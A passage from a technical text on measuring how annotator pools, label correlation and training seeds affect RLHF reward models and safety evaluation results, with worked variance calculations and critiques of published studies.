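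The same data leave hardly any doubt that the pools differ. The ratio of the pool mean square to the residual mean square is 18, and a ratio that large would occur about twice in a thousand studies if the pools were interchangeable. The laboratory can therefore be confident that annotators matter, but it can estimate the size of their effect only very roughly. The seed component is known no more precisely, with an interval from 0 to about 29. A paper that reports "79 per cent annotators, 7 per cent seeds" from such a table overstates the precision of its estimates.

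Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, recalls that Brennan called this uncertainty the "Achilles heel" of the theory. Convenient methods can also understate it. The traditional formula that Li describes gives the pool component a standard error of 3.8, and an interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from −1.8 to 13.1. The upper limit is much too low, because a variance estimated from four values has a long right tail. Li recommends the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, but tested it on tables of 100 people by 20 questions. Four pools allow only 35 different resamples, some of which contain a single pool four times.

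Extra seeds barely reduce this uncertainty. If each pool had a hundred seeds and the pool component were still estimated at 5.67, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 79. Christensen and colleagues make the same point about medical measurements, where precision requires more observers and not just more patients. Five levels of each factor are also few. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the reward functions accounted for 50 per cent of the variance on one task, with an interval from 0 to 90. On another task they accounted for 96 per cent, with an interval from 66 to 100, so a small design can identify a dominant source when there is one.

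### Comparing two training methods on the same labels

Many papers care less about the rate itself than about whether a new method lowers it. If both methods use the same labels, the calculation should start from the differences. Suppose the rates in the four-pool table belong to method A, and the laboratory also trains method B on every pool's labels with the same seeds. The invented differences, B minus A, are:

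| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Pool 2 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Pool 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Pool 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A pool whose labels raise the harmful-response rate of both methods by 2 points has no effect on this table, because the pool's main effect cancels. Only the interaction between pool and method remains, meaning the extent to which B's advantage depends on who labelled the data. The mean squares are 2 for pools, 0 for seeds and 1 for the residual, so the pool component is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, compared with 5.67 for method A's rates.

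If we treat the seed component as zero, the standard error of the average difference is 0.41. With four pools, the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution is 3.18, so method B lowers the rate by 2 points, give or take 1.3. If the laboratory had tested B with different annotators and seeds, the standard error would have been about 1.7, and a difference of 2 points would have been inconclusive.

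*FlowCred* (2026), on training models that generate video, gives the general formula for matched seeds. Over *M* independent pairs, the variance of the average difference between two candidates *k* and *j* is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\sigma_{kj}}{M}$$

where σ_kj is the covariance between their results. Independent seeds remove the last term. Matching therefore pays when the same draw helps or hurts both candidates. Shared labels will often do this. A shared seed number may not, because two algorithms can use the same number to make quite different random choices. The covariance is then close to zero and matching the seeds gains nothing, though it does no harm.

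In the invented example, one pool with three seeds would give the difference a standard error of √(0.33 + 1/3) = 0.82 for a claim about new pools, and adding seeds could not reduce it below 0.58. Anand measured such a limit for model judges. Adding test questions does not reduce judges' disagreement about which system is better, just as adding seeds does not reduce pools' disagreement about which method is better. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, two judges with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, where 1 means no error. One judge needed 77 questions to match that and could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

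Generalizability theory distinguishes absolute error from relative error. In Kishore's account for model raters, absolute error includes the raters' overall severity, while relative error includes only the effects that can change the order of the things they rate. Absolute error is the appropriate measure for a harmful-response rate, and relative error is appropriate for comparing methods on shared labels.

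### Negative estimates

The estimated seed component in the table of differences is (0 − 1)/4 = −0.25. An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though the variance itself cannot, because it comes from subtracting one uncertain number from another. Negative estimates are common in small studies. If four pools were interchangeable, a design with three seeds would produce a negative estimate of the pool component about 55 per cent of the time.

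Researchers usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero. Verhelst calls this customary for small values and gives an example from PISA, the international school tests, where the rater component in Australia was −0.02 per cent of the variance. Christensen and colleagues object that this introduces bias, because it removes the estimates that are too low and keeps those that are too high, so the average over many studies overstates the variance. They recommend reporting the negative figure and looking for its cause. The cause may be too few observers, or a model that doesn't fit, for instance when measurements that should be positively correlated are negatively correlated.

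A retraining study can use both practices. The table of components should show −0.25, so that a later analysis can pool it with other estimates without bias. The error bar should use zero, because using −0.25 lowers the standard error of the average difference from 0.41 to 0.29, and nothing about the seeds justifies that extra precision. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative estimates while solving for the remaining components and sets them to zero only in the report.

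Software may apply its own rule for negative values without much notice. According to SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, the software raises negative confidence limits to zero, and the interval may then fail to contain the estimate. A pool component of zero with a wide interval is weak evidence that annotators don't matter. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) suggest that a larger sample may help.

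### From individual annotators to a pool

Part of a pool effect is simply the luck of which individuals the laboratory hired. Let *u_k* stand for how far the outcome would move if annotator *k* had supplied all the labels, and let *n_k* be the number of labels that annotator actually supplied. If each person influences the model in proportion to their labels, the pool effect is the weighted average of the *u_k*. For independent personal effects with variance σ²_u, its variance is

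$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k n_k^2}$$

The quantity *n*_eff is the effective number of annotators. Survey statisticians use the same formula, due to Leslie Kish, for samples with unequal weights.

If 40 people each supply 100 labels, for a total of 4,000, the formula gives 4,000²/(40 × 100²) = 40. If four of them supply 500 each and the other 36 share the remaining 2,000, it gives about 14. Both pools have 40 annotators, but the variance from personal effects between hiring rounds is almost three times as large in the second. A paper that reports only the number of annotators omits this difference.

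*n*_eff is an approximation because real training is not a weighted average, and it can be badly wrong when annotators specialise. If only three of the 40 labelled the prompts about weapons, and the safety test is mostly about weapons, then the effective number of annotators for that test is at most three. The laboratory should calculate *n*_eff separately for the kinds of item that most affect its outcome. Majority voting also means that influence is not proportional to the number of labels a person supplies, since someone who is always outvoted has no influence.

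Some causes affect everyone in a pool at once, such as the instructions, the screening test and the place of recruitment. Their variance adds a term that the number of people does not reduce:

$$\sigma_a^2 = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2$$

This gives a rough check on where a pool component comes from. If each pool in the first table had 40 equal annotators, personal effects alone could produce the pool component of 5.67 only if σ²_u were 40 × 5.67 = 227. Models trained on single annotators would then differ with a standard deviation of 15 points around an average rate of 12 per cent, which is hard to believe because no rate can fall below zero. A laboratory with such a result should look first for a difference between its pools, such as screening. If the effective number of annotators were 14, the required standard deviation would be about 9 points, which is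 less implausible.

The effect of instructions that all the pools share is harder to detect because it shifts every rate in the table by the same amount. This changes the grand mean but none of the variance components. The laboratory can measure the effect only by varying the instructions, as Kern and colleagues varied the layout of their hate-speech task.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that an error bar can mislead when it omits a source of error shared by all the labels. The study used language models to judge pairs of chatbot answers. Its simulations built 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one wording of the instructions to estimate the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 pairs, the intervals contained that average about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, they contained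 it only 78 per cent of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and one wording. Collecting more labels from one pool of annotators under one set of instructions can likewise narrow an error bar around the wrong value.

The size of the shared term depends on which instructions the researcher counts as acceptable alternatives. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing found that four wordings of the prompt accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording didn't ask for a letter, so many answers were cut off before they gave one. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share to 70 per cent.

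## Finding annotator effects in the preference data

Training models on several annotator pools is the direct way to measure a pool component, but it is expensive. A laboratory can first look for differences between annotators in the labels, which costs little if the dataset has the right structure. Few public preference datasets have it.

### What the dataset has to contain

The dataset needs a persistent identifier for each annotator, which can be a pseudonym, so that an analyst can link all of one person's labels. Without these identifiers, the analyst can't tell a minority with a settled preference from a whole pool of annotators who waver, as in the earlier example of blunt refusals.

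Several people also have to label the same items. Otherwise, an annotator who often chose the cautious response may have received more items where that response was better.

Finally, items must be assigned so that annotators aren't tied to particular topics or dates. *Who and What?* found such a tie in a hate-speech dataset, where Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings. By coincidence, more Hindu annotators had received texts full of non-standard words, and they tended to rate those texts as not hateful. Similarly, if one vendor's staff worked in March and another's in June, and the developers replaced the model that wrote the responses between those months, the labels will differ even if the two groups have identical tastes.

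Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which two annotator pools could be compared on the same items. MultiPref and the human judgments for MT-Bench allowed this. HelpSteer2 did not, because its release contains only aggregated scores and no annotator identities. PRISM has identifiers for all 1,500 participants, but only one person took part in each conversation, so it did not allow the comparison either. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants choose their own topics and found that some topics were more common among people of a particular background. A participant's low scores may therefore reflect the topic or the person.

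Two other datasets have more overlap. Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts.

| Dataset | What people judged | Overlap | What an analyst can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
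| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs of responses from six models | Two crowdworkers and two screened experts per pair | Expert and crowd labels on the same items | The way a pool was recruited and the two individuals who judged each item |
| MT-Bench judgments | Pairs of responses from six models; 3,355 votes | The benchmark's authors and recruited experts both judged 292 cases | Authors' and experts' labels | The same, with far fewer items |
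| PRISM | Responses in 8,011 conversations | None | A person's own consistency, where an exchange happens to recur | Annotator and topic |
| HelpSteer2 | Attributes of single responses | Not visible in the release | Nothing about annotators | Everything about annotators |
| Community Alignment | Sets of four responses; 233,319 comparisons | At least ten people on 2,582 prompts | Annotators and items, on the shared prompts | Annotator and topic in later turns, where annotators write the prompts |
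| PluriHarms | 150 prompts, from 0 to 100 for harm | Complete: all 100 people rated every prompt | Severity of the annotator and harmfulness of the prompt | Chance variation and a person's reaction to a particular prompt |

PluriHarms has a crossed design with one rating per cell, so its residual has the same ambiguity as the residual in the four-pool table. The dataset also lacks the responses needed to train an ordinary reward model.

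Disagreement in PluriHarms and Community Alignment is probably higher than in everyday labelling. PluriHarms aimed to take 84 per cent of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where people disagree most. Community Alignment prompted a model for responses "that represent diverse values", which gives annotators more to disagree about than several samples of the model's usual answer would.

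### Labels from one person are correlated

Suppose a laboratory has 40 people label 100 items each to learn how often annotators prefer the more cautious of two responses. Someone who likes caution will choose the cautious response on many items, so each further label from that person adds less information than a label from someone new.

Let each label have variance σ², let any two labels from the same person have correlation ρ, and let different people's labels be independent. The variance of one person's total over *n* labels is then

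$$n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

Independent labels would give *n*σ². The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the total number of labels *N* by it gives the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 367 independent labels would (4,000/10.9). If the true share is near 50 per cent, the correct 95 per cent interval is about ±5.1 percentage points, while one that ignores the correlation would be about ±1.5.

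Asking the same 40 people for another 100 labels each would raise the effective sample size only from 367 to 383, and it could not exceed 40/0.1 = 400 however many labels they gave. Spending the same money on 100 labels each from 40 new people would raise it to 734. The formula assumes equal workloads, and uneven ones reduce the effective sample size further.

The correlation depends on what is measured. If the interface shuffles the two responses, the number of times an annotator chose the left-hand one will show almost no correlation, even if that annotator always chose the cautious response.

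*Who and What?* shows how large the correction can be by reanalyzing POPQUORN, a dataset of 13,036 ratings from 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments are. When the analysis allowed for differences between comments but not between annotators, Black annotators' ratings were an estimated 0.18 points higher than the reference group's on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding a personal baseline for each annotator barely changed the estimate, to 0.19, but raised its standard error to 0.16. None of the demographic effects that had been statistically significant remained so.

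The standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6, a design effect of about 13. For comparing demographic groups, the 13,036 ratings carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With an average of 50 ratings per person, this design effect implies a within-annotator correlation of roughly 0.24.

The correction matters most for averages and for comparisons between groups of people. When the same people judge both items being compared, their personal baselines cancel, as the pool effects did in the comparison of two training methods.

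### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref assumes that annotators within a group do not vary, but Jha found that the two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1 per cent of the time. Two people who disagree have no majority, so comparing the pools requires a rule for handling splits, and the results depend heavily on that rule.

| Rule when a pool splits | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
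|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Use only items where neither pool splits | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

The first rule can itself create disagreement. If one expert chooses A, the other chooses B and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule counts A as the experts' winner and records a reversal between the pools, although three of the four people chose B. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by using only the 2,885 items on which the two people in each pool agreed. The pools named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of these, or about 265 items. On 246 comparable cases from MT-Bench, the authors and the recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time.

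Jha calls 9.2 per cent a floor, because unanimous items are likely to be easier. The 2.5 per cent in the table is consistent with this. If every split counts as a tie, only unanimous pools have a winner, so the 2.5 per cent is the same 265 or so reversals divided by all 10,461 items.

The reversal rate does not by itself show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose both pools came from one population in which, on every item, 82 per cent of people prefer one response and 18 per cent prefer the other. Two random pairs would both be unanimous with probability (0.82² + 0.18²)² = 0.50, and unanimous for opposite responses with probability 2 × 0.82² × 0.18² = 0.044. The reversal rate among items where both pairs were unanimous would be about 9 per cent, close to the rate Jha found. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing two pairs from the same pool,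 and therefore at least four people from that pool on each item.

The win rates are better evidence that the pools differ. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the labels differed only at random and every model appeared equally often, the shifts should have a standard deviation of about 1 point. Some models probably appealed more to one pool, although a few prolific annotators with unusual tastes could also have caused the shifts.

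Even so, expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six models in both MultiPref and MT-Bench. Reversals in favour of a model largely cancelled reversals against it. Only one rule changed the MultiPref ranking. That rule is hypothetical, and Jha attributes the change to an imbalance in the data, where B won 1.78 times as often as A.

### From six models to ten

Two neighbours on a leaderboard swap places if the change of annotators moves them by sufficiently different amounts. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points in Jha's data. If ten models were spread evenly over the range of win rates that the six models covered, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart. Each pair would then have a chance of 0.199 of swapping. If the nine pairs are independent, the chance that at least one swaps is

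$$1 - 0.801^9 = 0.86$$

The same calculation gives 0.28 for six models and 0.9997 for twenty. Jha also resampled the real MultiPref items and found that the two rankings differed in 28 per cent of the resamples. Jha treats this match with the six-model figure as a reason to trust the larger figures.

The match is probably a coincidence. The calculation assumes gaps of 4 points, but the gaps between the six real models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the closest pair alone had a 38 per cent chance of swapping, so the chance of any change on that leaderboard cannot be as low as 28 per cent. Applying the formula to the real gaps gives about 0.6. The resampling varies the items but keeps the shifts that these annotators produced, so it does not show what a new set of annotators would do.

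The estimate of 0.86 is also imprecise, because the standard deviation of 1.9 comes from only six shifts. If the shifts are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation is about 1.2 to 4.7, which puts the chance of a change among ten models between about 0.6 and 0.98. The direction of the argument is still sound, because even spacing is the most favourable case for stability. A new annotator pool will probably change the order somewhere on a crowded leaderboard, though possibly only by swapping two near-equal models. Jha's statement that a six-model leaderboard is safe is too strong.

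### Which pool a model annotator resembles

Jha also had three open-weight models judge MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. On all items, the planned main measure, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 percentage points, and two of the 95 per cent intervals reached zero. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points, and none of the intervals included zero.

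These effects are small compared with others in the same experiment. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24 to 45 per cent of items. When Jha changed only one judge's output format, from a structured object to a single token, the judge gave the same answer on just 47 per cent of 500 items.

Why the judges lean towards the crowd is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the labels. If that were right, the more consistent judges should have leaned further towards the crowd, but they leaned least, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possibility is that the judges' own preference training used labels from crowdworkers, but Jha has not tested this. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports that a model annotator "agrees with humans" should say which humans, and one who replaces experts with a model may be moving the labels towards those of a different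 pool of annotators.

### Steady differences, inconsistency and fatigue

Annotators can disagree because they have different settled views, because each person's answers vary by chance, or because people judge differently when they are tired or upset. These three causes produce different patterns in the data.

| Cause | Trace in the labels | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady personal difference | A person leans the same way across items and sessions | Identifiers and shared items |
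| Inconsistency | A person answers the same item differently, with no trend | Identifiers and repeated items |
| Fatigue or distress | A person's answers drift with time worked or with recent content | Identifiers, timestamps, item order and repeated items |

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found clear evidence of consistent differences between annotators. In one of their datasets, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. The researchers converted the labels and explanations into numerical representations, reduced the influence of the sentences being judged, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. It was right 57 per cent of the time from a single answer and 96 per cent from the average of 50 answers by the same person, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

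Part of this is writing style, such as the length of an explanation, which never reaches a reward model. But the four annotators also used the labels in different proportions. The study shows that consistent differences between annotators can exist, but four people are too few to show how large those differences are in a typical pool.

Chen and colleagues' check against chance is easy to adapt to preference data. They kept the four explanations for each item but shuffled the annotators' names among them 5,000 times, and found that the real annotators differed from one another more than the shuffled ones did. A laboratory could calculate how often each annotator chose the longer or more cautious response, then shuffle the names within each item in the same way and recalculate the rates. If the real rates are no more spread out than the shuffled ones, the data give no evidence of consistent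 differences between annotators on that feature.

In PluriHarms, a person's past ratings helped predict new ones. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 when the examples used ratings averaged across all annotators.

#### Measuring inconsistency

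Ghafouri and colleagues studied inconsistency using harm ratings from PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. As one substitute for repeated ratings, they compared ratings of prompts with nearly the same meaning. On three such pairs, 17 per cent of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This is good evidence that wording affects ratings, but it comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged equivalent.

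The finding that less consistent annotators are more lenient rests on a weaker measure. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings, and they treated a high ratio as inconsistency. But prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods will have a high ratio for a good reason, while someone who gives 95 to every mention of self-harm will look consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings on average.

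The headline claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts also seems too high. In the simulation behind it, which drew five annotators at a time, 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent) changed verdict when only the more consistent half of the annotators were used, and 11 prompts changed when only the less consistent half were used. The published percentage matches the sum of the two counts, but only the first count measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

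Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict a person's ratio from age, politics, education or any other trait in their data. The ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008). Removing a few unreliable annotators would therefore help little, and a laboratory should look first at the topics that produce unstable ratings.

Giving annotators the same item twice would measure their inconsistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that a reliable score for one person needs 15 to 20 repeats. At a 5 per cent rate, that person would have to label at least 300 items. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which would include about three repeats at that rate. Repeats in such a dataset can show how consistent the annotators are as a group,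 but not which individuals are unreliable.

#### Auditing for fatigue and distress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for the third cause. They hypothesize that long exposure to disturbing material may lead annotators to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare model responses.

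Suppose strain affects 20 per cent of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall preference for that response rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, however many labels the laboratory collects.

People who work the same shifts on the same material may also change together, so the design effect can apply to whole teams as well as to individuals. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 annotators in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, have an effective sample size of 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, so the example shows only how much a modest value would matter.

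The audit would check whether an annotator's choices drift during a session, whether they vary with the share of recent prompts that were distressing, and whether many annotators' choices shift at the same time. It has to account for changes in the topic, the model that wrote the responses, and the guidelines. For example, a simultaneous shift just after new guidelines is more likely to come from the guidelines than from fatigue. A laboratory can rule out changes in the items as the cause of a drift by presenting items in random order and repeating some early and late in a session.

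Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot that would measure the emotional style of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released language model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so even a clear result would not show that tired or distressed people label differently.

### Why demographics cannot replace identity

Some datasets record age, gender or country but have no identifier for each person. Several results suggest that people with the same demographic profile are not interchangeable.

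In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how each of 5,002 people would label toxic comments. The basic model had a separate output layer for each person. A second version added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and a third assigned people to those groups at random. For women's labels, the models' accuracy scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100. The differences between the models were not statistically significant for any group.

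Each person had supplied about 22 labels on average, so the experiment shows that demographics added nothing detectable to a short labeling history. Demographics may still help predict the labels of someone with no history.

In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because most of the variation was between prompts, which annotator traits cannot explain. Ten of the 13 traits and trait combinations in the simpler analysis were statistically significant, but that analysis gave each prompt its own baseline and did not do the same for each annotator. Because the 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people, the analysis probably overstates the evidence, for the same reason as the first POPQUORN analysis.

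Matching annotator pools on demographics does not make them equivalent either. *Who and What?* randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a toxicity dataset into halves with similar demographic profiles, and fitted the same model to each half's ratings of the same comments. Only about half of the detected effects appeared in both. A laboratory that replaces its annotators with people of the same ages, genders and countries should still expect different labels.

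Demographic data are still useful for testing whether groups of annotators differ on average, which matters if the labels are meant to represent a population. This comparison also requires annotator identifiers, to correct the error bars for repeated labels from the same person.

### From labels to a trained model

None of these measures shows how much a trained model would change with different annotators, because the disagreement rate alone does not determine what a reward model learns. Suppose that in each of two pools, 60 per cent of people prefer response A on some item. Two people from different pools will disagree 48 per cent of the time, yet both pools teach a reward model the same reward gap, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Now suppose that two pools always choose opposite responses to requests about weapons, which make up 2 per cent of the items, and agree on everything else. Overall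 disagreement is only 2 per cent, but the two reward models could favour opposite behaviour on the requests that matter most for safety.

The effect on the trained model also depends on the training settings. In the fatigue example, a rise from 50 to 53 per cent increases the fitted reward gap by about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, for a policy that reaches the optimum of the usual training objective, a change of Δ*r* in the reward gap multiplies the odds of one response over the other by exp(Δ*r*/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The odds therefore rise by 13 per cent when β = 1 and more than triple when β = 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum and generalises from one item to others, so a laboratory can find the actual change only by training models on different groups' labels and comparing them.

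## Measuring seed variation with the labels held fixed

A difference between models trained on two groups' labels means little until the laboratory knows how much two models trained on the same labels differ. To find out, it can keep the labels fixed, repeat the training with new seeds and measure how much the resulting models differ. This needs no new annotators, but the result depends on what the new seed changes.

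### What a new seed changes

A training script usually takes one number and passes it to several random-number generators.

| Source of variation | Where it enters | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of added layers | Reward model and policy | Yes |
| Order of the training data | Reward model and policy | Yes |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training | Reward model and policy, if the recipe uses it | Yes |
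| Sampled responses | Policy, in reinforcement learning or online DPO | Yes, if the software that generates them receives the seed |
| Split between training and validation data | Reward model and policy | Only if the script draws a new split in each run |
| Rounding in parallel arithmetic | Every stage | No |
| The pretraining run that produced the base model | Every stage | No |
| Settings tuned once, such as the learning rate | Every stage | No |

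The added layers include the reward model's output layer and, in many projects, LoRA adapters, which are small matrices trained while the original weights stay fixed.

Sampling responses during training can magnify small differences between runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. With a different seed, the model may generate different responses and so receive different rewards, even on the same training data.

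Rounding matters because the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs on the same machine. Repeating a run with the same seed measures this effect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a way to choose response pairs for labelling, trained reward models with five different seeds and then five more with the seed fixed at 42. Across the different seeds, the overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011, but the score in one category, which depends on subtle preferences, varied by 0.072. The score in a single category can therefore be much less stable than the overall average.

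### Running the measurement

1. Save the processed labels, the data split, the training settings and the test prompts, and load the same files in every run. A script that filters the data again for each seed may change which labels the model sees.
2. Rerun every stage for each seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* did this for five training recipes on three base models, starting each later stage from the checkpoint with the same seed. A laboratory that trains one reward model and reuses it for every policy leaves out the reward model's share of the variation.
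3. Repeat at least one run with the same seed, and test at least one finished model several times, to measure hardware noise and test noise.
4. Keep every run, including any that collapsed, and publish the individual results.

With more runs, the laboratory can estimate the spread more precisely. If results are roughly normal, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

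This procedure measures the total seed variation. To find how much comes from each stage, the laboratory can train several reward models and then train several policies with each one. Differences between policies that share a reward model come from the policy stage, and any extra variation between policies trained with different reward models comes from the reward models.

### Why the parts may not add up

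The standard reference on separating sources of variation, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), predates modern chat models. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues studied five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting whether molecules bind. They trained 200 models for each source of variation while holding the others fixed, and another 200 with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise.

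Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order or retuning the settings from scratch.

This experiment doesn't show that labels matter more than seeds. Each resampling changed the test items as well as the training items, and on the classification tasks a simple formula based on test set size predicted nearly all of the resulting spread. The resampling also kept each item's original label, so it gives no information about what other annotators would have chosen.

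Bouthillier and colleagues also warn that the separate variances do not sum to the total. A small experiment by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute* helps explain why. They trained 300-million-parameter language models, five in each condition, and changed the initial weights, the data order or both. They measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text.

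| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss | Variance, × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.007605 | 5.8 |
| Data order | 0.007213 | 5.2 |
| Both | 0.008207 | 6.7 |

The two separate variances add up to 11.0, well above the 6.7 found when both vary. An interaction between weights and order would produce this pattern, because adding the first two rows counts it twice. If σ²_w is the variance due to weights, σ²_o the variance due to order and σ²_wo the variance due to their interaction, then on average the first row estimates σ²_w + σ²_wo, the second σ²_o + σ²_wo, and the third σ²_w + σ²_o + σ²_wo. Solving the three equations gives about 63 per cent of the joint variance to the interaction, 23 per cent to weights and 14 per cent to order.

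With five models per row, these shares are very uncertain, and chance could explain the gap between 11.0 and 6.7. But the pattern fits earlier work, cited in the same paper, in which a tiny disturbance early in training was enough to cause most of the final variation. Once new initial weights have changed the course of a run, a new data order adds little variation. Error bars should therefore come from runs in which all the seeds change together, because adding up the separate components may overestimate the total variation.

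### Runs that share a fixed choice

Bouthillier and colleagues compare two ways to estimate a method's average performance. Their "ideal estimator" repeats the hyperparameter search and redraws every other random choice for each run. Their "biased estimator" saves compute by tuning the hyperparameters once and then varying some or all of the other random choices. It is biased because hyperparameters that suit one set of random choices may suit others less well.

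Runs that share a choice are correlated, like labels from the same person, so the design effect applies to them too. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, averaging any number of them gives a mean no more precise than that of 1/ρ independent runs. In the earlier four-pool example, the pool component is 5.67 out of a total variance of 7.17, so two runs on one pool's labels have a correlation of 0.79. However many seeds are run on those labels, their mean is no more precise than that of 1/0.79, or about 1.3, runs with a fresh pool each time.

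The experiments showed the same limit. Averaging 100 runs that changed only the initial weights, the usual practice, was no more precise than averaging two ideal runs, even on the task where it worked best. Changing everything except the tuned settings was as precise as averaging 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. This took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal estimator.

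A laboratory that holds its labels fixed should vary every choice the seed controls, since this takes no more resources than varying one. Its runs will still share their labels, their tuned settings and usually their base model.

### Reward models that agree only on familiar data

The shared base model can matter a great deal. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the seed that set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

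On validation data similar to the training data, the reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when choosing among new responses, so validation accuracy alone understates the effect of the seed. Given 16 candidate responses to a prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best more than half the time, on both summaries and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement by moving the policy towards responses unlike those in the training data.

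When one reward model overrated a response, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too, while reward models from other pretraining runs scored it lower. Few laboratories can repeat pretraining, so most seed studies support a claim about only one base model, and researchers should state this limit.

Eisenstein and colleagues also combined five reward models into an ensemble, for instance by taking the median score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. Ensembles produced better policies than single reward models did, and they worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs. Some errors remained because every member made them. Policies trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answers, and those trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long.

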